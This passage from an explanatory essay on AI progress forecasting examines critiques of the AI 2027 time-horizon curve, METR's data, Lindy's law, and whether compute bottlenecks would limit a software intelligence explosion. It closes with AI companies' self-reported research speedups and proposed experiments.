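The date when the curve reaches an infinite horizon does not depend on the starting horizon. If models had started at 15 nanoseconds, they would have needed 44 months to reach 15 minutes and one more month to reach infinity. When a reader set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds in the published simulation, the most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

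Titotal accepts that a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date can still be a useful approximation over a short period, but finds little evidence for this particular one. The forecasters argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Titotal doubts that this holds for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones. The forecasters also cited the faster progress since 2024, but many other curves could fit that too.

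To show how little METR's data narrow the choice of curve, titotal fitted two accelerating three-parameter curves to them. The curves fit almost equally well, but for 2030 one gives an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. A wider set of six curves, each with a plausible rationale, gave dates for the arrival of a superhuman coder ranging from mid-2026 to never.

The model then added a further acceleration to account for AI's help with AI research, so even the "exponential" version grew faster than exponentially. When titotal ran the calculation backwards, it implied that this help alone made AI progress about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster.

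### The authors' response and their grading

Lifland checked titotal's critique for factual errors before publication and accepted some of its points. He agreed to remove one argument for the accelerating curve, about shrinking delays between training and release, after titotal showed that it would count against the curve. He also agreed that a widely shared graph of the forecast was not representative of the model. His revised forecast treats the 10% as uncertain and moves his median for a superhuman coder back by about two years, to 2030 in the version he preferred. But it also raises the probability that growth eventually becomes faster than exponential to about 90%, with the acceleration often starting later.

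AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) concludes that progress on the measures for which the scenario gave numbers was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with a predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

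In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between about 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so its adjusted range is mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central version of the model that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph that titotal had criticised, which contained an error. The first result means the model's early forecast was good. It is weak evidence about the shape of the curve, though, because the accelerating curve in the table above is only about a fifth higher than the exponential after a year, a difference well within METR's margin of error.

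The two curves separate clearly in the second year. For the end of 2026, the version of the model that matched the scenario gives an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. METR's longest tasks take 30 hours, which is too short to confirm a horizon of that length.

The authors have moved their dates both later and earlier. By early 2026, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median estimate of late 2029 for when a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought this forward to mid-2028, and the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its timelines slightly again.

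### Curves that fit equally well

Titotal compared curves mostly by eye, using 11 data points. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) compared them more formally, using results on individual tasks. His method, which comes from educational testing, estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, so two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. He tried four curves for how ability grows over time and found that they fit the newer data about equally well.

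The table gives Moss's average dates for reaching 50% horizons of one month and 125 years. He treats the 125-year horizon as a possible threshold for automated coding.

| Growth of the horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

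The three curves that keep rising give dates less than a year apart for when AI can do tasks that take one month of work. The choice among them matters mainly for distant thresholds, but whether the curve levels off matters for near and distant thresholds alike.

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, as in *AI 2027*. The data did not shift his estimate of that date from the range he had assumed beforehand. A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 would favour an exponential or a slightly faster power law. Moss added the older models and still found little difference in how well the curves fit.

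These comparisons assume that a doubling of the horizon means the same thing at every length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used the data to determine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a person. Difficulty rose fairly steadily for most lengths, but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

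The flat stretch does not overturn the trend, and Nguyen and Fithian say they are not challenging the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability directly from its results on all the tasks, the estimates followed METR's published horizons almost exactly. The flat stretch is more a reason for caution about the future, because nobody knows how difficulty rises for tasks longer than a day. Another flat or steep stretch there could make steady improvement look like a leap or a stall.

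### How long an unexplained trend should last

If forecasters can't tell from the data which curve is right, they need another reason to expect the trend to continue or end. Alexander recommends first trying to understand what produces the trend. For those who can't, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, which says that a process will last about as long again as it already has.

The reasoning starts from the assumption that the present is a random moment in the life of the trend. If the trend has lasted t years, it will end within the next s years only if more than t / (t + s) of its life has already passed. At a random moment, the probability of that is

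1 − t / (t + s)

Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old in 2026. The chance that it ends within two more years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The formula equals one half when s = t, so the trend has an even chance of lasting another seven years.

This formula gives the trend a median of seven more years. The average is infinite, because a few trends last an extremely long time, so Alexander's statement that a trend will last about as long again "on average" is true only of the median. The formula also gives a one-in-eight chance that the trend ends within a year.

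The answer depends heavily on when the trend began:

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition, 2012 | 14 years | 13% |
| Alexander's earlier possible start, 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| The start of METR's series, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| The faster growth of the time horizon, 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

Someone who applies the rule to the 89-day doubling time should therefore be much less confident than someone who applies it to AI progress in general. The rule gives the chance of any change in the trend, so the 22% includes the possibility that progress speeds up.

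The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to ask how long a trend will last when it has become striking or started to look fragile. Not every process becomes more durable with age, either. If a trend had a constant 5% chance of ending each year, its chance of ending within two years would be about 10%, however old it was. The aircraft speed record had been rising for about 70 years by 1976, and no jet has beaten that year's record since.

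Alexander uses the rule mainly to shift the burden of proof. In his view, anyone who says that AI will never reach some level should either offer a model of what will stop it or explain why the default doesn't apply. Some forecasters have such a model. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) expects growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending. Developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was small, but they can't do so for long once it is a large share of the total. Whitfill and colleagues' model of a compute slowdown also gives a reason for slower growth, though mostly after 2028.

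Lizka Vaintrob argues that people who study a trend's drivers one at a time tend to overrate the obstacles. An obstacle is usually visible in advance, while its solution may not exist yet or may come from a part of the field that the forecaster isn't studying. The 2022 forecast that good text would run out made this error by leaving better filtering out of its projections. This argument is a reason to give the overall trend some weight even when an obstacle looks serious. It doesn't show that obstacles can be ignored, since chip designers had good reason to expect heat to limit clock speeds.

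### What the line leaves out

Other critics doubt that finding the right curve would settle much. Gary Marcus objects that the 50% standard allows too many failures, and METR's figures give him some support. Opus 4.6 completes half of 12-hour tasks, but it reaches 80% success only on tasks lasting a little over an hour.

The failures are also less random than one might expect from "50%". On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user could rely on the model for tasks in the first group, but couldn't identify them from the time horizon.

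Estimates of the 80% horizon vary far more than those of the 50% horizon. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 42 minutes, while Moss estimated about 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task. A statistician who works with METR got results for recent models about twice as high as METR's. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate. If they do, Marcus's objection changes the dates more than the trend. In Moss's exponential version, requiring 80% success on a random task moves the date for one month of work from September 2028 to October 2030.

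Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object that the line does not measure what matters. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about the danger of superhuman AI, and no number of hours on METR's chart marks the point at which a system becomes dangerous.

The same difficulty affects economic forecasts. METR cautions that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day's work in any job. METR's test tasks come from a few technical fields, have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and require no knowledge of a particular company. Models do considerably worse when people judge the whole result, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work.

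The *AI 2027* forecasters also disagreed about the time horizon AI would need to be a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic thought an 80% horizon of one and a half months would be enough, while Lifland thought it would have to be ten years. Lifland's figure is 80 times Jurkovic's, or a little over six doublings. At seven months per doubling, their predicted dates for a superhuman coder would be almost four years apart even if they agreed about the curve.

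## Whether computing power would hold back AI that does AI research

AI progress could accelerate if AI systems take over AI research, as they do in *AI 2027*. Skilled researchers are scarce, but if software could do their work, a company could run thousands of copies of it at once. Any better algorithm those copies found would let the company run more copies, or smarter ones, on the same chips. Progress might then be faster than every past trend, since those trends came from research done by people.

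The main objection is that research also needs experiments. Testing a new training method means training a model with it, and that takes computing power, which software cannot supply. If a company had a million AI researchers and no new chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that progress could plausibly keep speeding up even if the amount of hardware stayed constant. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of compute would probably prevent this. They disagree about how far extra labour can make up for missing compute. Whitfill and colleagues' model of a compute slowdown leaves out labour, so it doesn't address this disagreement.

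### A production function with compute and labour

Both sides use a formula from economics, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments, L is the amount of research labour and a is the weight of compute. Y, K and L all equal 1 today, so Y = 5 means progress five times as fast as now. The number ρ describes how easily compute and labour can replace each other. It determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is the same for every mix of the two.

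When ρ is zero, σ is 1 and more labour always helps, though less and less. When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the scarcer input sets a ceiling. If compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to nothing, which leaves

Y = a^(1/ρ)

With equal weights (a = 0.5) and ρ = −0.2, that is 0.5^(−5), or 32. The table gives the pace of progress for different amounts of labour, with equal weights and constant compute.

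| Research labour | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −0.5 (σ = 0.67) | ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10× | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 100× | 10 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000× | 32 | 10 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 100,000× | 316 | 20 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 4 | 2 |

A hundredfold increase in labour brings progress close to its ceiling at ρ = −1, but at ρ = −0.2 progress is still well below its ceiling after a 100,000-fold increase. The ceilings also leave out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would slow progress further.

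### Epoch AI's case for a strong limit

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that a software explosion was about as likely as not if researchers' effort was the only input to progress. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* describes the assumption that progress also requires data from experiments as more realistic. Among the software fields Epoch AI had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about 3–4× a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show whether more labour could replace them.

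Epoch AI uses evidence from other industries to estimate how strong the limit is. One study of American manufacturing put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. With that value and equal weights in the formula, unlimited labour would speed up progress only five- or sixfold. Epoch AI concludes that an explosion would stall before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

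Epoch AI also points out that software libraries, AI coding tools and laboratory equipment have already automated much research work, with only marginal benefits. If one part of the work gets faster, the remaining parts limit overall progress. Epoch AI calls all this evidence low-quality and does not rule out an elasticity of 1 or more, but treats a software explosion as unlikely by default.

### Davidson's reply

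Tom Davidson answers this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply, because they typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold. A software intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. Studies that cover longer periods also tend to find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because companies reorganise production around whatever they have plenty of. Fast AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks.

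Manufacturing studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone doing research at a company were as good as its best researcher.

Better researchers could also get more out of the same chips. They could run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully, stop failing ones early and make the code more efficient. A washing-machine factory has few comparable options. Davidson adds that a compute shortage prevents an intelligence explosion only if it blocks every route to better AI, including those that need few large experiments.

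He finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He bases this judgement on his own reasoning and conversations with researchers. Because he infers ρ from the ceiling he expects, the formula adds little independent support.

Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year and without more hardware. Better algorithms are usually estimated to triple effective compute each year. At that rate, the gain would take about ten and a half years, so progress would have to average more than ten times its present speed to achieve it in one. This would be impossible if progress could speed up only two- or fourfold. With ρ = −0.2, reaching that speed would take roughly a thousand times as much research labour.

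Davidson says that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results early in an explosion, when labour is 10 to 1,000 times what humans contribute. The results are similar at the lower end of that range, but at 1,000 times, progress is 10 times as fast with ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast with ρ = 0. That is a large difference when estimating how many years of progress would happen in one year.

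### The starting point

The ceiling is a multiple of today's pace, so it depends on how scarce each input is today. In the online discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a reader imagined a company with today's chips but only one researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than normal. If that company's inputs are set to 1 and ρ is −0.4, then under the formula it could speed up less than sixfold, however many people it hired. Real companies with the same chips clearly advance much more than six times as fast as that company would.

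Davidson replied that equal weights would be wrong for such a company, because it could not use the chips it had. Real AI companies pay heavily for both chips and top researchers, so neither input seems to be a hard limit yet. This supports using the formula, but it also makes the weights important.

If companies spend money wherever it helps most, the weight of compute equals its share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put this share at about two-thirds. With ρ = −0.2, the ceiling then falls from 32 to

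(2/3)^(−5) ≈ 7.6

which is too low for Davidson's explosion even with unlimited labour. If compute had a weight of only one-third, the ceiling would be 243.

The reader also noted that compute for experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while labour had grown only about 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, compute's share of companies' budgets should have shrunk as it became cheaper, but AI companies spend heavily on it. A defender of the bottleneck argument can answer that useful experiments have also grown larger, so companies need more compute just to run the same number.

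### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and examined how the companies' mix of compute and staff changed as prices changed. If a company minimises its costs, the formula implies that

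ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. The slope of the line is the elasticity. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages. With an elasticity of 0.7, a company would use 1.6 times as much compute per employee, and its spending on compute would fall by about a fifth relative to wages. With an elasticity of 2.58, it would use six times as much compute per employee and spend three times as much on it relative to wages.

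Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58. On this result, compute and labour are good substitutes and a software explosion is plausible.

They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, rather than compute in general. The number of such experiments a company can run is roughly its research compute divided by the compute of its largest training run. In this version, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

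The answers differ because the price of a unit of compute fell relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. As compute became much cheaper, the companies bought far more of it, as if they were substituting it for labour. But training runs grew so quickly that near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still spent more on them, which suggests that labour could not replace experiments.

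Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis for DeepMind alone, for the years since 2020 and without 2024. The elasticity stayed between about 1.5 and 2.6 in the model with raw compute, and at or below zero in the model with near-frontier experiments. The contradiction therefore comes from the choice of model, not from a few unusual observations.

The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make their estimate near zero badly wrong. Epoch AI has since estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, which would make research compute about nine times training compute.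 Using the wrong ratio would not change the estimated elasticity if the true ratio stayed constant, but it would if the true ratio drifted over the years.

Davidson also objects to the near-frontier version on the grounds that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments because training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips. This counts against a very strict limit, but it is weaker evidence against a moderate one because companies were also hiring many more researchers.

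### More experiments from the same chips

The argument so far treats the supply of experiments as constant when compute is constant, but better algorithms can also make experiments cheaper. If algorithmic efficiency A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and also train twice as many test models of a given ability. Both inputs to research then grow with A:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × F(A × K, A × L)^λ

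F is the production function from above. As in the model of a compute slowdown, β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ how much extra research effort helps. Doubling both inputs doubles F whatever the value of ρ, so A can move outside the bracket:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β + λ) × F(K, L)^λ

Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). This rate rises over time if λ is greater than β, that is, if the return to research, λ/β, is above 1. Whether it rises no longer depends on the elasticity of substitution.

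Estimates of λ/β lie close to that threshold. Ho and Whitfill give growth rates for OpenAI's compute and staff that imply a value of about 0.96. Measuring research effort by the number of published papers gives central estimates above 1, with very wide ranges. If experiments do not come to need less compute, a return of 0.96 is much too low, because with an elasticity of exactly 1 and two-thirds of the weight on compute, only a third of the return remains, or about 0.32.

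Reducing the compute that experiments need could help less in practice. Tests on small models help only if the results carry over to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the past gains they could explain depended on scale, and a method that helps only in large training runs is hard to discover in small ones. Experiments also use compute largely to train models, while AI systems doing research use it to run, so better algorithms may improve the efficiency of one more than the other. If the two inputs are complements, the one that improves more slowly determines the pace of research.

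If better algorithms made experiments cheaper, the effective price of compute fell faster than the price of chips, and the four laboratories responded less strongly to the fall in price than the first calculation suggested. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted for this, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. This is below 1, although the margin of error includes 1.

### What AI companies report about their own research

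Companies that already use AI in research have published figures on how much it helps, but nearly all these figures are self-reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from copying short pieces of code from chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. By the company's count, the amount of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since an agent can write a lot of unnecessary code.

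Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. In April 2026 its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025. In a survey for the same model's system card, engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and an influential 2025 experiment found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

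In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures. The company also reports no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. This is compatible with the 26% figure because, even if the AI's part took no time and people had to do only the other 74%, the same staff could complete only about 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as much work.

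OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart from the company in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from close to zero in February to about $600 in late August. That would be $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending suggests that OpenAI finds the agents valuable, but it does not measure how much they speed up research.

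OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) claims that the company now has an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities, and agents needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

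### How strong the feedback would have to be

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, uses such figures to estimate whether AI's help with research is already enough to make progress accelerate without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They conclude from a rough calculation that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

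The calculation measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Past data suggest that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Efficiency and research inputs have each grown about 3× a year, so the economists take the return to research as 1. This means that progress gets harder as efficiency improves, and research effort must double with each doubling of efficiency to keep up the pace. For AI to supply that effort, a 4.5-point gain in capability must double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

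To estimate the actual effect, the economists take Anthropic's reported fourfold gain at face value. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared when measured gains from AI were still close to zero. The gain per point is then

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, engineers would have needed to become almost 12 times as productive.

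Several adjustments could move this result in either direction. The fourfold gain applies to engineers' tasks, but research also needs compute. If labour has a weight of one-third, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures, quadrupling it raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. But the gain probably did not build up evenly. If all of it came with the last eight points, the recent rate would be 17% per point, just above the threshold.

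The return to research is also uncertain. An Epoch AI researcher guesses that algorithms improve 10× a year. If that is right and research inputs grow as the calculation assumes, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough. But OpenAI's 100-fold increase in coding suggests that research inputs now grow faster than that, which would lower the return. The 15% threshold is useful for defining what to measure, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to tell whether AI progress is above or below it.

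An acceleration could also be brief if efficiency gains run out quickly. If two parts of a training method use equal amounts of computing power and AI can improve only one, the whole method can become at most twice as efficient. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can likewise improve at most twofold. Alternatively, the acceleration might be limited to tasks whose results can be checked quickly, which include some parts of AI research.

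Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that help harvest apples but pick only the low-hanging ones. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors needed roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models the already highly optimised program and up to $10,000 each to spend on improving it. The models found some improvements cheaply, but largely stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. AI labour reached diminishing returns well before human labour did on this task, so computing power may not be the tightest limit now.

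Companies also add compute over time, since revenue from better models pays for more chips. The economists include this feedback loop in their theory but have not yet estimated its strength. Two of them write in METR (2026) that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Forecasters are also divided. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert saw a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster saw an 8% chance. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. His forecast concerns a different event from the study's, because a fully automated laboratory could still progress slowly if it ran short of compute or if ideas became harder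 to find.

### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and from the existing company data. They propose giving different researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each achieves. Random assignment would avoid a problem with the company data, which is that the best-funded companies may also have the best researchers.

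An experiment to estimate ρ has to change the ratio of labour to compute by much more than a factor of two. According to the table of paces above, doubling labour with constant compute speeds up research 1.41-fold if ρ is 0 and 1.40-fold if it is −0.2. No realistic experiment could detect that difference, even though only the value of −0.2 implies a ceiling. In the formula, cutting compute to a tenth changes the ratio as much as multiplying labour by ten, so a company could run the test by taking chips away from some teams. A team with a tenth of its usual compute would keep 32% of its output if ρ is 0, 28% if it is −0.2 and 18% if it is −1.

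*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests randomly varying both labour and experimental compute. This would be expensive with human teams, but AI agents could supply the labour more cheaply, and a company can increase their number a hundredfold. The results would then apply to AI labour, which has different weaknesses from human labour. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Managers may have useful intuitions about a doubling, but few have experience with a hundredfold increase in researchers.

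To test whether small training runs can replace large ones, researchers could develop algorithms at small scale and measure how well they work in larger runs. If the gains carry over reliably, a company can do much of its research with little compute. Researchers could also train models with old and new algorithms on the same data, to find out how much past progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. To estimate AI's effect on research directly, a company could give randomly selected staff a newer model while others keep the previous one.

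Some of these tests need a training run at the scale of the largest models, which only a few companies can afford. Outsiders could still learn a lot if the companies published how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. There is no public data on the share that goes to agents.
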